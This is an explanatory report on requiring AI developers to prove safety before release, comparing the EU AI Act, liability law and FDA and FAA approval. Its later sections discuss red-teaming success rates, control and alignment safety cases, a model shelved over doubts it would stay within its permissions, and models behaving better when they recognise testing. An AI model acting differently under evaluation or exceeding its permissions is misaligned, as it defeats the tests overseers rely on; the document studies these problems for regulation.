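# Requiring AI developers to show safety before release: the EU AI Act's risk tiers and other legal approaches

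## What it means to require proof of safety before release

Some laws require the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) product to show that it meets safety requirements before the public can use it. Companies can usually release software without doing this, and are held responsible for any harm afterwards. The European Union's AI Act includes several such requirements, China and South Korea have their own rules, and a few US states require the largest developers to publish how they manage risk. Some of these laws only require a developer to publish a document online, while the strictest proposals would let a regulator keep the product off the market.

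A hypothetical chatbot called Heron illustrates the differences. It answers questions on any topic, including the user's medicines, and the company that built it also trained the large AI model it runs on.

### Before release and after harm

An ex ante rule is a legal duty that a company must meet before it releases a product. An ex post rule applies after release. The main ex post tools are liability, recalls and fines. Under liability, an injured person sues and a court makes the company pay. In a recall, the company takes the product back, which for a chatbot on its own servers means switching it off. Fines can enforce either kind of rule. A regulator may fine a company because its product hurt someone, or because the company released the product without the tests the law requires, whether or not anyone was harmed.

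Legislators have mostly regulated digital technology after the fact (ex post). According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), legislators worldwide have chosen to hold online services liable only after an actual breach of law, for instance when a platform knows that it hosts illegal material. The paper treats limits imposed in advance (ex ante) as exceptions for cases such as nuclear technology and human cloning. Its list is too short, since medicines and airliners also need prior permission, but the paper fairly describes how software companies have worked until recently.

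The timing of a rule largely determines who carries the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. Suppose Heron tells a user to double the dose of her heart medicine and she ends up in hospital. Under an ex post rule, she carries the burden. For example, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products will cover products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. To win compensation under it, she must prove that Heron was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

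An outsider will find that hard to do with a complicated AI system. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, worked through a set of use cases for the European Commission's research centre and concluded that liability law needed revision to lighten the burden on victims. The directive lightens it by requiring the company to disclose relevant evidence once the user has shown that her claim is plausible. The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, or if Heron broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that sort of injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company may rebut each of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the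 time, which could be a generous defence for a technology that researchers understand so incompletely.

Under an ex ante duty of proof, the company has to produce evidence about Heron's safety before anyone uses it. If the evidence is inconclusive, Heron stays unreleased, whereas in court the same doubt would protect the company. This matters a great deal for AI because so much about its risks is uncertain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from medical regulators, found that risk modelling for large general models was poor or non-existent.

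Several proposals would reverse the burden of proof by law. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, would have the law presume high-risk models unlawful until the developer justifies them, starting with the most troubling practices of the largest firms. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, would require developers to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds that a regulator sets. The usual reason for putting the burden on developers is that they know more. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), they also get information earlier, and some of what they know is tacit, so even a duty to share information would not fully pass it on.

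Supporters of liability answer that courts can act without anyone first agreeing how much risk is acceptable. The Institute for Law & AI makes this argument against approval systems, which require officials to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks while experts still dispute the risk assessments. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that liability would still fall short for the most capable models, for three reasons. Negligence is very hard to prove when models are so poorly understood and lightly regulated. Some harms could cost more than the company is worth. And courts seldom hold firms liable for following standard industry practice, so firms have little reason to develop better safeguards.

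The EU directive partly answers the point about negligence, since a claimant has to prove a defect rather than carelessness. But no rule of evidence helps when the company cannot pay. Compulsory insurance, bought before release, might help because the insurer would pay for harm up to the policy limit. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists it among ex ante measures, along with licences and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

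A legislature can require approval before release and also impose liability for harm. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the two exist side by side in many industries. Under the EU directive they reinforce each other, because if a company ignores a safety requirement before release, an injured user gains the benefit of a presumption in court.

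### Five degrees of legal strength

Ex ante duties range from light to heavy, and it is convenient to mark off five degrees: disclosure, notification, self-certification, outside certification and approval.

Disclosure rules require the least of a company. The company publishes a safety framework, a document stating which risks it tests Heron for, which results will make it act, and what it will then do. It chooses the tests and thresholds itself and can release Heron the same day. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, works largely this way. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, as GovAI explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026), and government bodies can then check the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, finds the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports in the laws of New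 York and Illinois.

Under a duty of notification, the company must also tell an authority about Heron before release and hand over a file on it. This gives the authority time to examine the product and perhaps raise objections, but the company doesn't have to wait for its answer before releasing Heron. Notification can come long before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to require notice before large training runs, when there is no product yet to examine.

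Self-certification changes what the company must do, because the law now sets requirements, for example on accuracy, security and record-keeping. The company tests Heron against them, keeps the results on file and signs a declaration that Heron passes. Under EU law, a provider shows that it has met the requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment, and the product carries the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles. No outsider has to read the file before launch, but an authority may ask for it later and order Heron off the market if the declaration proves false.

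The law can instead require an outside certifier to assess the product. In the EU this is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Heron cannot go on sale without the certificate, so the company no longer decides for itself whether Heron complies. The certifier only checks Heron against written requirements, and it should not reject a product that meets them because it thinks the product is a bad idea.

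A regulator with the power of approval can make that wider judgement. Under approval regulation, as Carpenter defines it, the firm must first run experiments on its product, and the regulator then uses the results to decide whether all or part of it may go on sale. Many governments require a fee, a form or a test before a business may sell something, but Carpenter does not count this as approval regulation because the decision does not rest on experiments that the regulator required. For Heron, the company might have to run supervised trials with a few thousand users, submit the results and wait for a decision. Medicines reach the market this way. In debates about AI, "licensing" often means the same thing, but the term is looser. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes a licensing regime as one in which companies must seek permission before certain activities, which can include developing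 a system as well as deploying it.

The five degrees rank requirements by legal form, but their effects in practice can follow a different order. A disclosure law with heavy fines and active enforcement may change a company's conduct more than a self-certification that no authority reads.

### Four questions to put to every regime

The strength of the requirement mostly determines who evaluates the proof of safety. A comparison of whole regimes also has to cover what triggers the duty, what standard the evaluator applies, and what happens if the evaluator says no or does not answer in time.

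Laws differ in what triggers the requirement. A law may apply to particular uses, so that Heron is exempt as a general chatbot but covered once a clinic uses it to sort patients. It may apply to models with certain capabilities, in which case Heron is covered however people use it. Or it may apply only when a company offers a service to the public, so a company that keeps Heron for its own staff doesn't have to meet the requirement.

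A standard can be a list of requirements, a ceiling on risk, or a weighing of benefits against harms. Heron might satisfy one kind and fail another. For example, it could keep perfect records and resist every hacking attempt in the test plan, but give bad advice on medicines so often that a regulator weighing benefits against harms would refuse it. Legislators sometimes overlook that a standard has to be written before anyone can apply it. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

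Instead of refusing Heron outright, the judge might send it back for repairs, allow it only for adults or only for a trial period, or impose a fine and leave it on sale. It is harder to handle cases where the regulator doesn't reply. Say the company files its evidence on 1 March, the regulator has thirty days, and on 31 March nobody has replied. If the law treats silence as refusal, a short-staffed regulator can hold up products indefinitely without ever finding fault with one. If the law treats silence as consent, the same staff shortage means that companies in effect only have to notify the regulator, and Heron is released unexamined under a law that appears strict. A regime's strength therefore depends on its deadlines and budget as well as the power to refuse.

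### Models, systems and the companies responsible

Who must prove safety depends on the distinction between a model and a system, which people often blur in everyday speech. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product around it. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act describes models as essential components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. Heron is a system, made of a model plus a chat window, standing instructions and perhaps a filter that blocks dangerous answers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) observes that the boundary matters in practice because laws such as the EU Act seek to give model providers and system providers different obligations. If Heron's safety depends mostly on the filter, testing the model alone reveals little about the product. Nor does testing the product reveal much about what another company could do with the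 same model and no filter.

The EU Act also divides companies by role. Article 3, as published by the European Commission, defines a provider as whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that uses Heron to answer patients' questions is a deployer, but a patient who asks Heron something at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. If a start-up builds a travel assistant on Heron's model, the start-up becomes the provider of a new system, while Heron's maker remains the provider of the model.

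The same article defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. Some writers use "foundation model" to mean much the same thing. Any rule that requires proof of safety in an intended use is hard to apply to such models, because they have no single intended use.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are difficult to define in law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) defines them by whether they have dangerous capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm, but acknowledges that someone must then estimate whether a model has such capabilities before knowing whether the regulation covers it. Legislators therefore tend to use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is measured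 in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (word fragments) in its training text, then by six. If Heron's model has 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the total is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The measure is convenient because the company can calculate it before training starts. But it measures computation rather than capability, so a developer with better methods can produce an equally capable model that stays under the threshold.

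### How the idea entered AI policy

The European Commission proposed a regulation in 2021 that sorted AI systems by risk. Calls for something closer to drug approval followed in 2023. At a hearing in the US Congress, as Carpenter recounts, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called for rules that would encourage AI safety, and the emeritus professor Gary Marcus asked for a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed federal licensing, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* endorsed, and that December the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended an approval gate for foundation models. In the EU, the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's draft, and the EU published the AI Act in its official journal in July 2024. After amendments in 2026,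 the Act will not take full effect until August 2028, by the European Parliament's timeline. The United States turned towards testing before release in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that offers developers a voluntary government review and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted to go further, with a legal requirement that the government's testing centre examine the most powerful models before release.

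## How drugs and aircraft are approved, and what carries over to AI

People who want a government to approve AI models before release usually have medicines in mind. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, called for a system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Aircraft are the other usual example, and Anthropic, an AI developer, has modelled a proposal on how they are approved. Drug and aircraft regulators can both keep a product off the market, but they look at different evidence and rely on different people to check it.

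### How a drug reaches patients

US law forbids a company to ship an unapproved drug across state lines. To test one on people, the company needs an exemption, which it gets through an investigational new drug application. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, the company must submit its animal studies, a description of how it makes the drug, and its plans for the first trials. The agency then has 30 days to object. If it believes that volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or cannot tell whether they would, it imposes a clinical hold, which prevents the trial from starting. Otherwise, the trial may begin when the 30 days are up.

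Human trials come in three phases. In phase 1, 20 to 100 people take the drug over several months while researchers find out what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 lasts up to two years and involves up to several hundred patients, too few to prove a benefit but enough to collect safety data and plan the next study. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. *Step 3*, an FDA guide for patients, gives rough success rates of 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2, and 25 to 30% for phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

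The guide still tells companies to complete two large controlled trials before they apply, but the agency has relaxed that standard. In February 2026, two of its top officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial would normally be enough if other evidence, such as animal models or data on related drugs, confirmed it. Former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

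A company with good results files a new drug application, which must report every study the company has done. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is fit for review, and it inspects the factory. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists each examine their own part, as the FDA's *Step 4* explains, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The agency may consult an outside committee but doesn't have to follow its advice. A senior official then decides. At this stage, the company needs the agency's explicit approval before it can sell the drug.

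The approval covers a stated use in a stated group of patients, and the agency and the company agree on the wording of the label. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote those uses.

After a drug goes on sale, the FDA collects reports of side effects, searches health records for patterns, and can demand new warnings or withdraw the drug. But the agency has less power by then, because a company has much less reason to do what the regulator asks once its drug is approved. Companies often promise further studies as part of an approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a count of those promises for drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 five years later. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024), which draws on a workshop of FDA and AI experts, also found that the agency's power declines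 once a product is on the market.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The FDA acquired these powers slowly, and mostly after disasters. A 1906 law let officials act only against adulterated or mislabelled drugs that were already on sale. In 1937 a manufacturer dissolved a drug in a toxic solvent it had not tested, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to file proof of safety before selling a drug, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

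Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for more data, which extended the review deadline. The drug was still not on sale there when doctors abroad linked it to birth defects. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, thalidomide caused an estimated 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths worldwide, and deformities in 20,000 children.

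In 1962 Congress ended the automatic approval of drugs when regulators did not object. It also required companies to prove that a drug was effective for its intended use and that its benefits outweighed its known risks. Proof of effectiveness mattered because officials need to know a product's benefits to judge whether its harms are acceptable. That proof alone would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative.

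### Type certification of aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which rules apply. These are normally the airworthiness standards in force on the date of application, plus special conditions for any feature the standards do not cover. They also agree how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory tests or flight tests. The manufacturer carries out the calculations and tests, FAA engineers review the results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate. The factory needs its own approval, and so does each aircraft it builds. Once the aircraft are in service, the manufacturer must report serious defects, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

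The standard for an airliner is partly numerical. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at around one in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't cover a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can do because they know what the parts are and how they fit together. Drug companies have no such method for a new molecule, so they have to test it on thousands of people.

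The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and US law has long allowed it to delegate. Under a programme that began in 2005, a manufacturer can run an authorised unit and pay its members to inspect and sign documents on the FAA's behalf.

Boeing had such a unit when it developed the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017 as an amendment to a design from the 1960s. The aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

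Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise it and react within seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. During development Boeing also made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, and key FAA engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known of the change. A US House committee reported in 2020 that members of Boeing's authorised unit had in several cases failed to pass safety concerns on to the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

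The FAA delegated to Boeing's engineers because they knew more about the aircraft than it did. But their knowledge did not reach anyone with the authority to stop the aircraft who had no stake in its schedule. In December 2020, Congress tightened the programme by giving the FAA a say over who joins these units and requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not have replaced the engineers.

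An AI regulator would face the same temptation, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Even the FDA, which reviews the riskiest products itself, relies on industry for expertise in new fields. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, around a quarter of the FDA's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. The institute recommends charging developers a compulsory fee so that a regulator can afford its own staff and outside evaluators whom the developers do not choose.

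### Testing the conditions against AI

Carpenter and Ezell, a political scientist and a student at Harvard, see the combination of compulsory tests and a veto as central to drug approval. The veto lets the regulator decide how a company must test. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would have collected for itself, so the company runs more trials. Because most of the company's profit will come from newer drugs, it has reason to keep the regulator's trust. Carpenter and Ezell ask which conditions approval depends on and whether frontier AI meets them, but they do not judge whether approval is a good policy for drugs or anything else.

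Approval presupposes a defined product. The FDA approves a molecule and the FAA a design, and neither changes afterwards without notice. The chatbot Heron would change all the time, because its maker might retrain it on new data, rewrite its instructions or connect it to a tool that sends emails, and customers could modify it too. Any of these changes can alter the risk, and Carpenter and Ezell see no clear line at which a modified system becomes a new one. Evidence is also harder to pool than it is for patients who all took the same pill, because a thousand reports about Heron may concern forty different versions of it.

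Requiring approval only before a product reaches the market also relies on the product being harmless until then. Few people would want to steal a failed drug, but a thief could copy and run an AI model that its developer decided not to release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would also have to approve large training runs, and perhaps the data centres where companies keep the models.

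The outcome must also be measurable. Drug reviewers know where to look for most harms, especially in the liver, and have statistics on how often they occur. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 1,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one case. Now suppose Heron gives lethal advice in one conversation in a million. A test of 3,000 conversations has a 0.3% chance of catching it, yet at ten million conversations a day it would happen about ten times daily. Unlike a drug trial, a test of millions of conversations can be run cheaply and without risk to anyone, but it only helps if somebody knows what to look for.

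Carpenter and Ezell find the fit weakest here, because often nobody knows what could go wrong. They borrow from economics the ideas of Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them, and what they call deep ambiguity, in which people cannot even complete the list. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke bad behaviour, covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. Similarly, the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against letting the worst scenario anyone can imagine dictate the strictest rule.

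Companies and regulators have to agree on test methods too. Before a drug trial starts, the FDA and the company agree on endpoints, the results that will count as success. AI companies still mostly choose their own tests. Reviews by the US government have not settled the matter. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that officials had held models back and later released them without anyone knowing what would make a model safe enough. AI developers also cannot calculate safety as aircraft engineers do, because a trained network has no parts with known failure rates. Like drug companies, they have to rely on experiments, but unlike drugs, some models may behave better in a test than in use. Safety cases may give developers an agreed way to set out the argument that a model is safe, but developers and regulators would still need to agree on the tests that support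 it.

A legislature can more easily give a regulator the power to demand data. AI developers are reluctant to share information about their models, and drug companies would be too if the law allowed it. Giving a regulator this power would cost money. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. The AI Now Institute compares the FDA's 2024 budget of $7.2 billion with the 2023 budget of $430 million for the Federal Trade Commission, which handles much of US enforcement on AI.

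The incentive works only if a company cannot reach customers without approval. Selling a drug in secret is hard because doctors must prescribe it and insurers must agree to pay for it. Training a frontier model in secret is also hard because it takes a large data centre, whose owner would notice. Carpenter and Ezell regard this as a promising way to detect unreported models, but it becomes less effective if cheaper methods let small laboratories build comparable ones. Developers could also move to a country with looser rules.

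An AI developer that moves abroad can still cause harm in the country it left. A bad drug mostly harms patients in the country that approved it, but a model released in one country can help someone attack computers or spread a disease in another. How well a country's approval requirement protects it therefore depends on whether other countries have one too. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. The history of drug regulation gives some reason for hope, because European regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA but moved towards the American standard rather than weakening it.

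Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval of AI is impossible. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, alongside the statistics and pharmacology it needed, and regulators could learn from lighter AI rules how to run stricter ones. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the FDA learned from poisonings that killed people by the hundred, after which the country could still pass a better law. If the worst AI risks are as bad as some researchers fear, a government that waits for a disaster like thalidomide may not be able to use what it learns.

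### Which parts of the model still fit

The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts many of these difficulties but still wants an approval gate. After interviewing 20 experts, it compared foundation models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices and judged the models at least as complex and potentially as dangerous. It thinks a gate works best once a risk can be identified but before it can spread. For foundation models, it would place the gate before market release, because so many other companies will build on them. It would add another gate for high-risk applications. It notes that the FDA already regulates gene editing, which has very broad uses, by making developers name an intended use and allowing human trials in only a few cases.

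The AI Now Institute finds that FDA methods transfer best to finished applications, where a tester can check whether a product does a particular job. It doubts that anyone could list a base model's possible harms in advance, and for these models it suggests looking to how financial regulation treats systemic risk. It would at least require documentation of base models, including their training data, so that companies further down the supply chain have something to test against. The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

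The two institutes disagree less than it seems, because different risks can be detected at different stages. A tester doesn't need to know who will use Heron's model to find out whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent. But whether Heron prioritizes the right patients depends on the clinic, its patients and the clinic's instructions. It therefore makes sense to require approval of models for the first risk and of applications for the second, and a law that required only one would miss some risks.

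The AI Now Institute's strongest argument is that requiring evidence before sale produces knowledge. Before the FDA existed, people knew little about how medicines worked, including many of those who sold them. Companies paid for the research because they could not sell without it. Over decades, that requirement produced a field of expertise that doctors, insurers and university researchers could use to challenge the companies and sometimes the agency. The institute takes this point about medicines from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised on the study, and itself suggests that AI's opacity could be seen in the same way. AI risks may be so hard to measure partly because no company has had to measure them to sell its products.

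If good tests are lacking partly because regulation is lacking, a government that waits for them before it regulates could wait a long time. But regulation may not produce those tests. A government can force a company to pay for research but can't force the research to succeed, and some questions about how models work may stay unanswered however much companies spend. Drug regulation also developed alongside toxicology, which universities were advancing anyway.

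The AI Now Institute also wants developers to prove that their products work. It argues that people debating AI concentrate on harm and mostly take the benefits for granted, so nobody can say whether the benefits justify the risk. Requiring such proof is fair for a tool that screens job applicants, and it could keep some products off the market. The requirement is harder to apply to Heron, because its maker doesn't promise that it will do anything in particular.

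### Whether review would be too slow

In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 11.7 months to approve novel products after submission, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. Before a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, decisions took 21 to 29 months on average (Pharmacy Times, 2025). In 2025, its drug centre met its deadlines 96% of the time and approved 85% of novel drugs at the first attempt, according to RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*. The trials before the review commonly take several years. Aircraft certification also takes years. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and waited just over five years, and the all-new 787 took more than eight.

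AI developers can replace a model in less time than a drug review takes. By early October 2026 OpenAI had shelved its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests raised doubts about whether it would stay within its permissions, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In November the company introduced GPT-6.2 Astra. If new versions arrive every two months, five successors would be waiting by the end of a review as long as the median drug review. A regulator that copied the FDA's timetable would spend much of its effort on models that developers had already replaced.

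This is a good argument against copying the timetable, but a weaker one against requiring approval. Much of the time in drug development is spent waiting for human bodies to respond, and software tests don't have that delay. The FDA's first review, before human trials, takes only 30 days. An AI regulator could use a similar review to decide whether a new model can enter a limited trial, then decide on general release after seeing the results. Developers chose the current pace of releases while no one could make them wait, so the pace could change. Longer intervals would delay the benefits of new models, a loss that economists have tried to estimate for drugs.

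Even a 30-day review could not cover every update to every model, so the regulator would need a faster process for small changes. The FDA already has one for medical devices, and most AI products it handles have gone through it. A company can get a device cleared by showing that it resembles one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how each device can resemble the one before it while the latest bears little relation to the one the agency originally examined. The 737 MAX was also approved as an amendment to an older aircraft's certification. An AI developer with a deadline would have a strong incentive to describe its next model as a minor update.

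## What counts as evidence that an AI model is safe

Just as a drug company submits trial results for review, an AI developer can submit its model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, a record of attempts to break the model's safeguards, and a written argument that connects these results to a decision about release. Some developers already produce all three, and outsiders have begun to check them.

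### Tests, attacks and thresholds

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. The developer scores the model on tasks that would be useful to such a person, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Testers often use a version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They should also give the model the tools, time and good instructions that an attacker would, because a low score is weak evidence of safety unless the testers tried hard to get a high one.

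Outsiders can run such tests too, though they often depend on the company. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. It relied mainly on benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member, all provided by Anthropic. The scores covered 212 benchmarks. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tasks of its own, one of which required the model to carry out open-ended research and write it up. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could edit the summary before METR signed off.

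Tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have reached that point, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When a model gets full marks, a regulator can't tell from the score whether its abilities are slightly or vastly beyond what the test can measure.

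Red-teaming tests a model's safeguards rather than what the model can do. These safeguards may include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones), and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a crowd-sourced exercise that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks. Developers' own figures showed attackers succeeding less often over time, but a skilled attacker with ten tries still got through about half the time.

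An attacker's chance of getting past a model's safeguards depends heavily on the number of tries. If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, each try works about 7% of the time. A tester who tried each such attack once would see the safeguards hold about 93% of the time, but an attacker with thirty tries would get through about 88% of the time.

Someone also has to decide in advance what to do about each result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds in pairs, one for the danger and one for the safeguards against it. For Heron, the company might decide that if the model answers more than 60% of a set of expert virology questions, its safeguards must withstand fifty hours of attack by specialists. If they can't, the company stops until they can. Both numbers should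 follow from a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept, because without one nobody can tell whether the thresholds are strict or lax.

### The safety case

A safety case explains how the evidence is supposed to support the decision. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It suits regulation in which the authority sets a goal and the operator argues that its installation meets it, instead of following detailed rules that might not fit. Carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted the method.

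*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that must be either true or false, such as "Heron cannot help a novice break into a hospital's computers". Evidence is a fact that both sides can trust, such as Heron's score of 12% on a hacking test. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. In this example, the developer would have to explain why a low score on that test predicts failure against a real hospital. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and his co-authors, who come from safety engineering, found a published frontier AI example that gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument linking the two.

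Most frontier safety cases use one or more of three arguments, which Stelling and colleagues call inability, control and alignment. An inability argument holds that the model can't cause a given harm. A control argument holds that the model might be able to cause the harm, but safeguards would prevent it. An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm even if it could cause it.

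Developers have started to write safety cases. One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the risk that its models pursue aims the company did not intend, and its argument rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed. It is supported by four sub-claims, including one about experience with earlier models and another about deliberately adversarial training. The section also includes a review by Claude, the model family being assessed. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had also introduced safety cases, along with internal reviews at each stage before release.

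### A short case about biological weapons

Suppose Heron's maker claims that offering Heron as a hosted chatbot for the next six months will not materially raise the chance that someone without specialist training makes a biological weapon. The claim is deliberately narrow. It covers only a hosted model, so users never get a copy, and only six months, because new methods of attack may appear. The company should define "materially" with a number before it sees any results.

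The company could start by trying to show that Heron lacks the dangerous ability. It asks biologists to write questions about planning and troubleshooting, and Heron does badly on them. It then runs a trial in which one group of novices works on a harmless stand-in task with Heron's help and another group has only a search engine. If both groups do equally well, Heron seems to add nothing beyond what a search engine provides.

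Forty volunteers may be too few to reveal a real difference, and the company learns little from two weeks in a borrowed laboratory about what a determined person could do in a year. The stand-in task may leave out the step where Heron would have helped most. The results also may not hold if users find better ways to question Heron than the testers did, or if the company retrains it next month.

The inability argument was already hard to make for the strongest models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that, after internal testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone create biological weapons. All three added stronger safeguards as a precaution. Models have improved a great deal since, so a frontier developer today would probably have to rely on the control argument.

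For that argument, the company concedes that Heron is capable of helping but shows that its training, classifiers and account checks stop anyone from getting the help. As evidence, it reports that a team of experts attacked Heron for 300 hours without extracting a usable set of instructions. The benefit of adding layers of protection depends on whether they miss the same requests. If two layers each miss one dangerous request in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in 100 does when the same disguise works against both.

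The safeguards must also be switched on. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it retroactively raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk, though no higher than "low". Red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed a gap in where the company applied them. A thief who copied Heron's model could run it without the classifiers, so the control argument also depends on Heron's computer security. A regulator should note that Heron's claim covers only the hosted product.

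Finally, the company could argue that Heron is trustworthy. Since the harm starts with a user, the company would have to show that Heron recognises and declines dangerous requests even when no filter intervenes. The evidence would be how Heron behaves in staged conversations. But a user might get past its refusals by splitting a request into innocent questions, and Heron might behave better in staged conversations than in real ones. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more signs of this, and Anthropic lists the problem among the limitations of its own case, saying that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

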